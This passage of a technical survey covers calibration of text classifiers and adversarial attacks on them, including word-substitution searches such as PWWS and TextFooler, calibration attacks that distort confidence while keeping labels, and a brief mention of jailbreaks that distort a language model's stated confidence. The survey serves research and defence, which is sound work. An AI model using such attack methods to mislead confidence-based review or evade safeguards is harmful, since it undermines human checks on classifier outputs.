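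The table also lets us test whether the typed format itself improves calibration. Strands Decider 2B and Qwen3.5-2B start from the same pretrained model, and Strands was better calibrated both before and after recalibration. But before recalibration, Qwen3.5-4B, a general language model twice as large, had a lower calibration error than Strands. Strands learned partly by imitating the larger model's outputs, so its advantage over Qwen3.5-2B probably comes from its training rather than from the typed format.

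Some of the error that remains after recalibration may be sampling error, since the smallest test set had only 163 texts.

### A temperature fitted on other text

A developer who moves a classifier to a new kind of text often has no labels for it. Piccolo and colleagues simulated this by taking the temperature that suited each encoder on its own dataset and applying it to the other datasets. The ECE of tabularisai fell from 0.226 to 0.120 and that of XLM-EMO from 0.195 to 0.101, but both were still higher than the ECE of the typed decision models without any recalibration. The old temperature, 2.1 on average, was too low because the encoders made many more mistakes on unfamiliar datasets and their confidence did not fall enough to reflect this. A temperature chosen using labels from the new dataset could lower the ECE of both encoders to 0.059.

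In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) found that a temperature from elsewhere can even push the scores in the wrong direction. They fine-tuned twelve encoders to sort Reddit posts into four mental-health categories. The labels came mostly from the forum where a post appeared and are not diagnoses. Every encoder was overconfident at first, with a best temperature between 1.32 and 1.52. After scaling, every ECE was below 0.011.

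Boulila and colleagues then averaged the probabilities of three scaled encoders. The average was underconfident, even though each encoder had already been corrected, because agreement between classifiers is additional evidence for a label. If three classifiers give a label a probability of 0.8 for partly different reasons, the label may well be right more than 80% of the time, but the average is still 0.8. Applying a second temperature, 0.886, to the average made the scores more confident and lowered the ECE from 0.0063 to 0.0033.

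On a separate collection of Reddit posts, which covered two of the four categories, the same average was overconfident. Its ECE before the second temperature was 0.066, ten times as high as on the original data, and the best second temperature was 1.50. Using 0.886 there would have raised scores that were already too high. Boulila and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the temperature for each new source. For this collection, 892 labelled posts were enough to halve the calibration error.

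Boulila and colleagues also show how easily a test set can fail to be held out. Their collection contained 113,081 altered copies of posts, made by swapping synonyms and deleting words to enlarge the smaller categories. When they split everything at random, 50.2% of the test texts were either a copy of a training text or the original of one. A search for nearly identical wording caught only some of these, and 30.0% of the test texts it let through still had a copy or original in the training set. On such a random split, the classifiers' F1 score for the smallest category, which combines missed and false detections, was close to the maximum of 1. It fell to between 0.62 and 0.77 when each original and all its copies were kept on the same side of the split.

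Held-out texts can also distort calibration if versions of them leaked into the training data. A network is more often right about a text when it has trained on a version of that text, so its high confidence looks justified. A temperature fitted on leaked texts will tend to be too low for new ones.

### What a calibrated score allows a team to promise

The results for Jev also differ by dataset. Brom reviews several evaluations of it. Deußer and colleagues found it well calibrated on 37 datasets, while Sharma and colleagues found it systematically underconfident on an artificial benchmark. Fadli and colleagues found that its calibration error did not increase on regional languages of Indonesia, but its confidence scores became less useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its temperature of about 1.4 in the emotion study means it was overconfident there. These findings are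 compatible because each study used different texts.

Brom's own audit of Jev and Laya examines how far a team can rely on a threshold that looked good in a test. Suppose a team wants at least 95% of the labels its software accepts without a human check to be correct. The obvious method is to take a sample of labelled texts and choose the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted labels were right. If 190 of 200 accepted labels were right, the estimate is 95%, but the true figure could easily be 92%. In 147 of 190 evaluations, thresholds chosen this way missed the target accuracy more often than allowed.

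A stricter method, Learn then Test, allows a threshold only if a statistical test rules out, at a chosen error rate, that the true accuracy is below the target. For a target of 95% and an error rate of 5%, a threshold needs at least 59 accepted texts in the sample, even if all of them are classified correctly, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The method met its target in all 190 evaluations, but it often sent more texts to people than a similar rule without the same guarantee.

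The guarantee applies only if later texts come from the same population as the sample. Learn then Test and the similar rule met the guarantee in four of six cases on newly collected items. When Brom set Jev's threshold on English text and used it for 51 other combinations of language and region, the 95% guarantee held in only eight. A team that serves customers in several languages would therefore need labelled texts in each language.

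### How training makes language models overconfident

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Developers then usually train it further to produce responses people prefer. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, report that models are typically well calibrated after the first stage and become overconfident after the second. They tested this on multiple-choice questions, computing confidence with softmax over the answer letters alone, as in the classification method described earlier.

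Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people liked better. Xiao and colleagues observe that a model tends to put nearly all the probability on the preferred response, even if only, say, 70% of people would choose it. This tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all the probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

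Fine-tuning on questions with known answers lowered the ECE from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065 across several models and kinds of preference training. For models that need more fine-tuning to become more accurate, Xiao and colleagues add a penalty during training. They sort the training questions into bins by confidence, measure the accuracy in each bin, and penalize the model when its confidence differs from that accuracy. According to their theory, a model above some critical accuracy can't improve further without losing calibration. That threshold depends on the best accuracy a perfectly calibrated model of the same type could reach, which nobody can observe directly.

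The kind of further training matters as well. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared two methods on three Qwen3 models, using 500 training examples per task. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to give the correct answer letter directly. In reinforcement learning, it writes out its reasoning first and gets a reward if the final answer is correct. These are the results for the smallest model:

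| Training | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | ECE, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, OpenBookQA | ECE, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.5% | 0.299 | 78.8% | 0.190 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 0.074 | 79.2% | 0.046 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 0.244 | 86.2% | 0.115 |

The models were trained only on questions from CommonsenseQA, so the improvement from supervised fine-tuning carried over to a second set of questions. Reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy and slightly lowered ECE, but ECE fell because the model got more answers right, while its scores remained as uninformative as before. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, this implies an average confidence of about 97% before reinforcement learning and 98% after it. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average confidence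 to about 76%.

Yaldiz and colleagues trace the problem to the written reasoning. The model has already stated its conclusion before it writes the answer letter, so it only copies that conclusion and gives the letter a probability near 1 even if the reasoning is wrong. They changed the reinforcement learning to adjust the letter's probability directly, which lowered the ECE by up to 0.09 at about the same accuracy. Developers who use a reasoning model as a classifier should be especially careful with the probability of its final token.

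### Texts that can carry several labels

Some tasks allow any number of labels per text. A news article about a chess tournament in Norway might belong under "sport", "chess" and "Norway". A classifier for such tasks usually computes a separate probability for each label, and the probabilities do not have to add up to one. This means there is no single chosen label whose confidence can be compared with accuracy.

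*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration for each label separately because the two alternatives have drawbacks. One is to estimate the probability that the whole set of labels is right by multiplying the probabilities of all the individual decisions. With 103 possible topics and a probability of 0.99 for each decision, the product is only 0.36. With thousands of labels it is usually close to zero, which makes its calibration very hard to measure. The other is to put the decisions for all labels into the same bins, but then overconfidence on one label can cancel underconfidence on another.

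Even then, ordinary ECE can be low despite large errors, because most labels do not apply to most texts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are about chess. A classifier gives the chess label a probability of 0.9 for 100 articles, of which only 50 are about chess, and 0.005 for the other 9,900, which contain the remaining 50. The probability is 0.4 too high for the first group, but that group makes up only 1% of the articles, so the ECE for this label is about 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.004.

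Henning and colleagues sort the texts that get the label and the texts that do not into separate bins, with about as many bins for each group as the smaller one can fill. The error is then an unweighted average:

ECE_ML = (1/C) Σ_c (1/M_c) Σₘ |share_cm − average probability_cm|

Here C is the number of labels, M_c is the number of bins for label c, and share_cm is the fraction of texts in bin m that really carry the label. For the chess label, half the bins have a gap of 0.4 and the other half have a gap of almost zero, so the error is 0.2. This figure is much closer to what an editor would experience when the classifier suggests the label.

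Equal-width bins can also hold too few examples to measure calibration reliably. On a collection of news articles with 103 topics, 73% of the non-empty bins held ten articles or fewer, so their calibration gaps were mostly noise. The new method reduced that share to 22%. Henning and colleagues also tried nine combinations of bin count and minimum bin size, and the classifiers ranked the same in all of them.

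Their comparison of training methods shows that the loss function, the quantity that training tries to lower, can greatly affect calibration. With the usual loss, BERT had a calibration error of 0.078 on the news topics. Giving more weight to articles that carry a topic, by an amount that depended on the topic's frequency, raised the error to 0.148 overall and from 0.083 to 0.204 for rare topics. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already labels correctly with high confidence, lowered the overall error to 0.054 and slightly improved classification. Large language models that chose topics with the help of similar training articles were less accurate than the best fine-tuned classifiers and less well calibrated than BERT.

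### Why the figures differ so much

The ECE values in these studies range from 0.003 to 0.3, and differences between the classifiers explain only part of that range. About 85% of the posts in Boulila and colleagues' test set belong to one category, which their classifiers recognise almost perfectly, so errors on the other three categories hardly affect the total. Averaging the calibration error over the categories raised it from 0.0033 to 0.0106. The test set was also large, with 22,380 posts, so sampling error added little. The number of bins had a larger relative effect, since the ECE was 0.0028 with 10 bins and 0.0045 with 30.

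The emotion encoders were more overconfident than the mental-health encoders, with an average temperature of 2.1 on their own datasets compared with at most 1.52. Training choices may explain the difference. Piccolo and colleagues kept the version of each encoder with the best F1 score on validation texts. F1 depends only on the predicted labels, so overconfidence doesn't lower it. Boulila and colleagues kept the version with the lowest validation loss, which penalises confident mistakes, and trained on far more texts. Neither study varied these choices in isolation, so this explanation is untested.

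Class weights made calibration much worse in the news study, but when Piccolo and colleagues removed the weights' effect from the emotion encoders' probabilities, the ECE did not change. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured calibration differently. The news study's measure gives rare labels as much influence as common ones, while the emotion study's measure uses only the chosen label and counts every text equally. Correcting the probabilities after training is also different from training without weights.

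Disagreement between the people who label the texts also affects measured calibration. Suppose 60% of readers consider each of 100 film reviews positive, and the test set records the majority's view. A classifier that gives each review a score of 0.6 for "positive" matches the share of readers exactly. But all 100 recorded labels are positive, so its accuracy is 100%, its confidence is 60%, and its ECE is 0.4. Henning and colleagues cite this objection, which Baan and colleagues raised in 2022, and add that calibration scores always refer to the recorded labels.

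Better sampling, binning and labels would make these measurements more precise, but they would still be averages over unedited texts and would not show how often an edit changes the label. For example, Boulila and colleagues edited posts given to the mental-health classifier with an ECE of 0.0033. They took 282 posts that the classifier and all three of its encoders had labelled correctly, and removed the five words whose influence differed most between the encoders. The classifier's label was then wrong for 19% of the posts, compared with 2% when they removed five random words. Deleting words can change what a post says, so some of the new labels may have been justified.

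## Experiments that search for the edit that flips the label

Boulila and colleagues chose which words to remove from each post. Other researchers have written programs, called adversarial attacks, that choose the edits automatically. These programs try one edit after another, measure how the classifier's score changes, and stop when the predicted label flips.

### How the score guides the search

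Suppose a classifier gives the review "A funny film with a clever ending" a score of 0.90 for "positive". The program first removes each word in turn and records the new score. Then it tries near-synonyms for the words that mattered most and notes which one lowers the score furthest. With invented numbers, the results for four of the words might look like this:

| Word | Score without it | Best near-synonym | Score with the near-synonym |
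|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.70 | comical | 0.66 |
| clever | 0.78 | crafty | 0.71 |
| ending | 0.88 | finish | 0.87 |
| film | 0.89 | picture | 0.90 |

The program first makes the most effective swap, replacing "funny" with "comical", which lowers the score to 0.66. The label is still "positive", so the program keeps this change and also replaces "clever" with "crafty". The score falls to 0.35, so the classifier now predicts "negative" with a confidence of 0.65, and the search ends.

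The label stayed the same until the last step, so only the score showed that "comical" was a step in the right direction. The search's reliance on the score is also why the extremely confident classifier of Raina and colleagues seemed so hard to fool.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced a well-known search of this type, PWWS. It takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and swaps names for other names of the same kind. For each word i, it computes

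Sᵢ = P(correct label | text) − P(correct label | text with word i blanked out)

Dᵢ = P(correct label | text) − P(correct label | text with word i replaced by its best synonym)

priorityᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × Dᵢ

The program then replaces words in order of priority until the label flips. In the example, D is eight times as large for "funny" (0.24) as for "ending" (0.03), but their softmax weights differ only by a factor of exp(0.20 − 0.02), or about 1.2. The order therefore depends mostly on how far the best synonym moves the score.

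PWWS needs only the classifier's output, whereas HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., 2018) uses gradients and so needs access to the network. TextFooler (Jin et al., 2020) ranks the words by importance and accepts only substitutes that pass automatic similarity tests. BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and uses a language model to suggest others that fit the gap.

### How far accuracy falls

Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on film reviews averaging 326 words. It cut the accuracy of a convolutional network, an older type of classifier, from 86.55% to 5.50% while replacing 3.81% of the words, or about a dozen per review. For comparison, they swapped in random synonyms until the label changed, which replaced 22.01% of the words but lowered accuracy only to 45.36%. PWWS was less effective on news topics, where it reduced the accuracy of two classifiers from about 90% to about 56%.

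Changing one word in a film review flipped a classifier's label from positive to negative. When the review called the film "funny as hell", the classifier labelled it positive with 96.72% confidence. When "laughable" replaced "funny", the classifier labelled it negative with 74.78% confidence. The logit margin in favour of "positive" fell from 3.4 to −1.1.

Raina and colleagues ran four searches on DeBERTa, an encoder from 2020 that builds on BERT. They had fine-tuned it on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short film reviews.

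| Search | What it changes | Accuracy afterwards | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.96% | – |
| BAE | Words | 31.39% | 65% |
| TextFooler | Words | 17.82% | 80% |
| PWWS | Words | 20.42% | 77% |
| DeepWordBug | Letters | 20.11% | 77% |

DeBERTa's mean confidence was 97.08% on the original reviews and 86.04% on those that PWWS had altered. The second figure is surprisingly high, because a search that stops at the first flip could easily leave the score just past 0.5. The average may include reviews that PWWS failed to flip, but even if DeBERTa had been 100% confident about all of those, its mean confidence on the flipped reviews would have been about 80%. So the last swap must often have moved the score well past the point where the label changes.

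Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 film reviews and compared eight existing searches with their own. TextFooler flipped the label on 99.01% of the reviews, PWWS on 97.39% and BAE on 55.31%. Their own search flipped it on 99.70% and changed about 5% of the words.

Enhos and colleagues also noticed that effective swaps rarely work in both directions. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" helped turn positive reviews negative, but replacing "brainy" with "brilliant" did not necessarily turn negative reviews positive. When they reversed the swaps that worked on positive reviews and compared them with the swaps that worked on negative ones, only about 5% of the combined list appeared in both. They attribute this to how often the words occur in the data. A classifier can learn from many examples that "brilliant" signals praise, but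 it has far fewer examples of "brainy".

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, used a genetic algorithm. It keeps many edited versions of a text, combines those closest to a flip, as measured by the gap between the labels' scores, and adds further changes. On short film reviews, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.24% to 19.51%, while BAE lowered it to 36.49%, but it also changed more of the words, about a fifth compared with BAE's seventh. On news topics, the genetic algorithm lowered accuracy less, from 95.14% to 73.17%.

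In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) retrained five encoders on edited texts to make them more robust, then tested them on sentiment classification in Bangla. BAE still flipped 54.2% of the labels the encoders had got right, and TextFooler flipped 32.1%. Among the encoders, BAE flipped 40.2% of correct labels for MuRIL, which was trained on many Indian languages, but 64.2% for BanglishBERT, which specialises in Bangla mixed with English.

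The classifiers in these three studies are all encoders or older networks, so the results do not show how often the same searches would flip the label given by a typed decision model or a general-purpose language model used as a classifier.

### When one word is enough

Many successful searches change only one word. Xu and colleagues counted how often this happened with a BERT classifier. On short film reviews, one-word changes made up 49.2% of TextFooler's flips, 66.6% of BAE's and 66.2% of those found by CLARE, another search that uses a language model. On news articles, the shares were between 17.0% and 38.6%.

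Xu and colleagues then asked how many words in the whole vocabulary could flip a given text. Take N texts that the classifier labels correctly and a vocabulary of V words. For a text x and a word w, put w in place of the first word of x, then in place of the second, and so on. Let A(x, w) be 1 if the classifier gets at least one of these versions wrong, and 0 if it gets them all right. The flip capability of the word, κ (kappa), is the share of texts that it can flip:

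κ(w) = (1/N) Σₓ A(x, w)

The classifier's robustness to single-word changes, ρ (rho), is the share of all text–word pairs in which no position produces a flip:

ρ = (1/(N × V)) Σₓ Σ_w [1 − A(x, w)]

The two are linked by a short proof. The double sum contains N × V ones, which contribute exactly 1 after the division. What remains is the sum of A(x, w) over all pairs, divided by N × V. Summing over the texts first turns this into the average of κ over the vocabulary, so

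ρ = 1 − (1/V) Σ_w κ(w)

Suppose there are four reviews and three words. "Dull" can flip three reviews, "online" one, and "table" none, so their flip capabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which average one third. The robustness is therefore two thirds, the share of word-review pairs with no flip (eight of twelve).

Xu and colleagues computed κ for BERT by trying every word at every position. The robustness was 90.9% on news and 83.8% on film reviews, so an average word could flip 9.1% of the news articles and 16.2% of the film reviews. The vocabulary had about 30,000 words, so nearly 4,900 of them could flip an average film review from some position. The most effective 0.1% of words, about 30, could flip as many as 38.7% of the articles and 49.4% of the reviews.

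These figures come from training texts. In a separate comparison on film reviews, robustness was 86.4% for a sample of the training texts and 77.2% for test texts, so the classifier was easier to flip on reviews outside the training set.

Like the gradient estimate, κ and ρ do not measure whether the edited sentence still makes sense or keeps its meaning, so a low ρ does not prove a defect.

Xu and colleagues also ran a search that did consider meaning. It tried only words with a high flip capability and favoured fluent sentences similar to the original. Changing one word flipped BERT's label on 93.5% of the film reviews and 82.7% of the news articles it had labelled correctly. Human raters judged that 93% of the edited reviews and 87% of the edited articles kept their original label. If these rates hold for all the flips, about 87% of the correctly labelled reviews and 72% of the articles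 had a one-word edit that changed BERT's label but not the correct one.

### Do the edits keep the meaning?

Other checks were much less favourable. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) quotes a review that calls a film a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. The new label was reasonable because the edit had changed the review's meaning.

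Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They set 4 as the minimum for a valid edit, but TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of an earlier genetic search averaged 2.70. Half of TextFooler's edits also increased the number of errors a grammar checker found. When the researchers added the grammar checker to TextFooler and raised its similarity thresholds to match human judgement, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

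Some flips remained even under these rules. A BERT classifier labelled the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but labelled it positive when "film" became "films", although the edited sentence still advises against watching.

Several later evaluations supported the criticism. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports that crowdworkers tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw it in context. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four common methods of choosing substitutes produced many words that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. One reason is that programs using WordNet ignore which sense of a word the writer meant. In the appendix to Ren and colleagues' paper, for example, random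 synonym replacement turns a "love story" into a "honey taradiddle".

BAE can choose a word that fits the sentence but changes its meaning. In an example from Singh and colleagues, it replaced "powerful" with "short" in a sentence praising a low-budget film, and "short" reads naturally there but isn't praise.

However, an edit can change the meaning of a text without changing its correct label. One search tested by Singh and colleagues altered a news report about a bill on space tourism so that the Senate passed it on Thursday instead of Wednesday. The report is now false, but its topic is the same, so a topic classifier should give the same answer. An edit can also change the correct label without changing the meaning. Morris and colleagues mention a classifier that distinguishes modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" may change the correct label.

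Asking people to label the edited text is a better way to find out whether a flip is a mistake than asking them to rate its similarity to the original. In the largest study to do this, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 participants film and service reviews, some of them altered by one of nine searches that had flipped a classifier's label. Participants correctly labelled 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the edited ones. They also recognised 60.3% of the edited texts as altered by a computer.

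The participants chose the correct label only 55.4% of the time for edits by BAE and CLARE, little better than chance. They chose it 74.8% of the time for PWWS and 85.9% for TextFooler, and the TextFooler result was not significantly different from the result for the original texts. BAE's flips are therefore weak evidence that a classifier is unreliable, but most of TextFooler's flips do reveal classifier mistakes, even when the wording is awkward.

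Smaller evaluations, usually by the developers of a search, report better results:

| Evaluation | Texts | Correct label, originals | Correct label, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, convolutional network | Long film reviews | 98% | 93% |
| Ren and colleagues, recurrent network | Long film reviews | 93% | 88% |
| Ren and colleagues, news classifier | News articles | 63.9% | 58% |
| Enhos and colleagues | Long film reviews | not reported | 95.6% |
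| Dyrmishi and colleagues, all nine searches | Film and service reviews | 88.78% | 71.86% |

*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) also found that people's accuracy on long film reviews was only 2% lower after the edits. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators chose the same sentiment label before and after a synonym swap for 85% of the original texts, but for only 71% of the texts that a search constructed to be vulnerable to the swap.

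The length of the texts may explain part of the disagreement. Changing a dozen words in a 326-word review leaves plenty of other evidence of the reviewer's opinion, whereas a single adjective may express the whole opinion in a one-sentence review. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues' raters found that only 69% of TextFooler's edits to short film reviews preserved the label, while its edits preserved the label much more often in Dyrmishi and colleagues' mixture of long and short texts. But length does not explain everything, because Xu and colleagues' one-word edits preserved the label for 93% of the same kind of short review.

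Changing one word can change the meaning of even a long review. Ren and colleagues present an edit to a scathing film review as a success for PWWS because it needed only one substitution, but that substitution replaced the reviewer's rating of "1/10" with "7".

People do not seem to be better than programs at finding valid edits. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which people tried to flip a classifier's label under explicit rules about preserving the text's meaning. Their edits were no more natural or faithful to the original meaning than those of the best programs, but they needed only a handful of attempts per text, while a program might need thousands.

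Another reply to the criticism is that odd wording is neither necessary nor sufficient for a flip. Enhos and colleagues examined 500 edited sentences because their annotators had called the edited reviews "clunky" and "unnatural", and BERT might have failed only because it had never seen such sentences. BERT labelled many very unusual sentences correctly and some fluent ones incorrectly. Odd wording could still make a flip more likely.

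Two of these results give a rough estimate of how often TextFooler causes real mistakes on short film reviews. It flipped 80% of the labels that DeBERTa had got right, and about 69% of its edits to such reviews preserve the label, according to Xu and colleagues' raters. Together, these figures imply real mistakes on about 55% of those reviews, assuming that edits made against DeBERTa preserve the label as often as edits made against BERT. Morris and colleagues' figure of under 20% is based on stricter rules, which also reject edits that contain a grammatical error or change a detail irrelevant to the label.

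### From a possible flip to a likely one

A high success rate means that a program can find an edit that flips the label for most texts. It does not measure how often a typo or a different choice of words would change the label, because the searches try many edits and report only the one that worked. In Enhos and colleagues' comparison, TextFooler ran the classifier 107 times per review on average, BAE 805 times and PWWS 1,439 times. One search modeled on animal swarms needed more than 100,000 runs per review.

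A failed search does not prove that a text is stable. Of the film reviews that Singh and colleagues' BERT classifier had labelled correctly, BAE flipped 57% and the genetic algorithm flipped 77%. Someone who had tried only BAE would therefore have missed possible flips in at least a fifth of these reviews.

The single-word measures come closer to showing how often an edit flips the label, but they also involve a search, because a word counts as able to flip a review if it works at any position. On average, a random word could flip 16.2% of the film reviews when placed at the best position in each. If the position were also random, the chance of flipping a 32-word review would be between 0.5%, if only one position works in each review the word can flip, and 16.2%, if every position does. Most random replacements would also produce nonsense that few writers would submit.

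Ahmed and colleagues' experiment allows a more direct comparison, because two of their methods rewrite a text without querying the classifier. One paraphrases the text with a language model, and the other translates it into English and back. Each produces a single new version. On the same retrained encoders, paraphrasing flipped 15.3% of the correct labels and translation 21.5%, compared with 54.2% for BAE. Nobody checked whether the original labels still fit the rewritten texts, and in at least one published example the paraphrase had changed the meaning.

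## Experiments that move the confidence and keep the label

A search can also change the confidence score without changing the predicted label. Accuracy then stays the same because it depends only on the labels, but a flag based on confidence relies on distorted scores. Researchers have distorted scores in this way by altering the input, and also by rescaling the logits without changing the input or the network's weights.

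### Four calibration attacks

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) uses a program that makes small changes to an input and runs the classifier after each one. The program keeps a change only if the predicted label stays the same and the confidence moves in the desired direction. The paper defines four forms of attack. The last column below shows what each would do to a two-label classifier with 90% accuracy if it succeeded completely on every input.

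| Attack | Effect on confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | Lowers it as far as the label allows | 0.40 |
| Overconfidence | Raises it towards 1 | 0.10 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lowers it for correct answers, raises it for wrong ones | 0.55 |
| Random confidence | Moves it to a randomly chosen value | about 0.17 |

With two labels, the confidence cannot fall below 0.5. If the classifier stays right 90% of the time while every score drops to just above 0.5, the ECE is 0.40. Raising every score to 1 instead gives an ECE of only 0.10. Random confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 differ from the accuracy of 0.9 by an average of 0.17.

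Maximum miscalibration is the only form that requires knowing the correct labels, and it does the most damage to a confidence flag. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly, and the flag sends every text with confidence below 0.90 to a reviewer. The reviewer would get the 90 correctly labelled texts, and the software would accept the 10 mistakes. Low confidence would have an AUROC of zero for detecting mistakes, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

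### The upper bound on ECE

The value of 0.55 is the highest that any attack of this kind could reach. Obadinma and colleagues prove that for a classifier with accuracy q and K labels, the ECE cannot exceed

1 − q/K

Confidence is the largest of K probabilities that add up to one, so it is at least 1/K. Count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. The confidence in a correct answer can then be at most 1 − 1/K away from the outcome, and the confidence in a wrong answer at most 1 away. A share q of the answers is correct, so the average distance is at most

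q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

The gap in a bin is never larger than the average distance of the answers in it, because distances in opposite directions partly cancel. The bound therefore also applies to the ECE. For q = 0.9 and K = 2, it is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The bound is higher with more labels, because the confidence in a correct answer can fall further. The ECE of a classifier with four news topics and the same accuracy could reach 0.775.

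### Results on images

The main experiments all use images. Obadinma and colleagues tested two kinds of network, ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer, on photographs of objects and on German traffic signs. The following results are for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The network's accuracy was 88.1% both before and after the attacks.

| Attack | Average confidence | ECE |
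|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 |

The bound for this classifier is 0.99, well above the 0.606 that the strongest attack reached. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the difference to the limit of 1,000 steps per image. The strongest attack needed to run the classifier only 73 times per image on average. It raised the ECE to between 0.397 and 0.616 across both networks and all three image collections.

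The overconfidence attack lowered the ECE in four of the six combinations of network and collection. On Caltech-101, another set of photographs, the Vision Transformer was right 96.1% of the time with an average confidence of 0.825. The attack raised the confidence to 0.881, closer to the accuracy, and the ECE fell from 0.137 to 0.081. A team that monitored both ECE and accuracy could therefore have mistaken the manipulation for an improvement.

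Lowering the confidence took fewer runs than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that ResNet-50 had scored at about 0.90, the program needed an average of 8.5 runs to lower the score by 0.10 and 36.5 to raise it by the same amount. Softmax explains at least part of this difference. With two labels, the logit margin has to change by 0.81 to move the score from 0.90 to 0.80, and by 2.40 to move it to 0.99.

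Programs that detect altered images were also often worse at detecting calibration attacks than ordinary attacks, which flip the label. One detector, SpectralDefense, separated original CIFAR-100 images from those altered to flip the label with an AUROC of 1.00. Its AUROC was 0.71 for the underconfidence attack and 0.52 for the overconfidence attack, which is close to guessing. It did much better on traffic signs when the attack used the network's gradients, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 for each form tested.

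### Defences against calibration attacks

Temperature scaling gave almost no protection against the maximum miscalibration attack. It lowered ResNet-50's ECE on unaltered CIFAR-100 images to 0.034, but the attack raised it to 0.643, slightly higher than the attacked model's ECE without scaling. A single temperature moves all scores in the same direction, while this attack makes correct answers underconfident and wrong answers overconfident.

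Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images, reduced the ECE after the attack to 0.431 but also lowered accuracy to 79.0%. A method called Adversarial Attack on Attackers achieved a lower ECE of 0.225. It slightly changes the logits that the classifier returns to misdirect the attack's search.

Obadinma and colleagues propose their own defence, compression scaling, which reached an ECE of 0.218. It divides the range of possible confidences into a few bins and maps each one to a narrower bin near the top of the scale. This lowers the ECE because an accurate classifier is right on most inputs, so its confidence should usually be high. However, the mapping keeps the scores in the same order. If the attack has given wrong answers higher scores than correct ones, that order remains, and flagging low-confidence cases for review still selects the wrong ones. They expect much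 of the original order to survive the attack because raising the confidence in wrong answers takes so many steps, but ECE cannot confirm this because it does not measure ranking.

### What carries over to text

The figures for images may not apply to text. A program can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, and so adjust the confidence gradually. In a text, the smallest edit replaces a character, and even that can change the score a lot.

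Word searches show that an edit can lower a classifier's confidence in a text's label without flipping the label. In the earlier example, a search that stopped after replacing "funny" with "comical" would have been an underconfidence attack. But many successful searches change only one word, and the last swap often seems to move the score well past 0.5. It may therefore be harder to lower the confidence to just above the point where the label flips for a review than for an image.

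*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests how text attacks affect the confidence that language models state in words. The attacks include small changes to the input and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model disregard its usual restrictions. They seriously distorted the stated confidence, but they could also change the answers, so they do not separate confidence from the label as strictly as the image attacks do. The results also don't show how far the same edits would move a probability computed from logits.

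### Rescaled logits that make a classifier look robust

Raina and colleagues made their DeBERTa film-review classifier extremely confident by using a very low temperature, without editing any text. Any edit that flips the original classifier's label also flips this version's label, yet all four searches found fewer such edits. The table shows the accuracy after each search, down from 88.96% before the searches.

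| Search | Original scores | Scores close to 1 | Scores close to 1, search run on recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

On news topics, the effect was even larger: the rescaled classifier kept an accuracy of 84.79% under TextFooler, compared with 31.63% for the original.

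The earlier example shows how rescaling can hide the score differences that a search depends on. The review scored 0.90 in full, 0.70 without "funny" and 0.89 without "film". Dividing by a temperature of 0.04 raises the three logit margins from 2.20, 0.85 and 2.09 to 54.9, 21.2 and 52.3. All three scores are then within a billionth of 1. A program that stores about seven digits records each as exactly 1, so the recorded scores no longer show which word matters.

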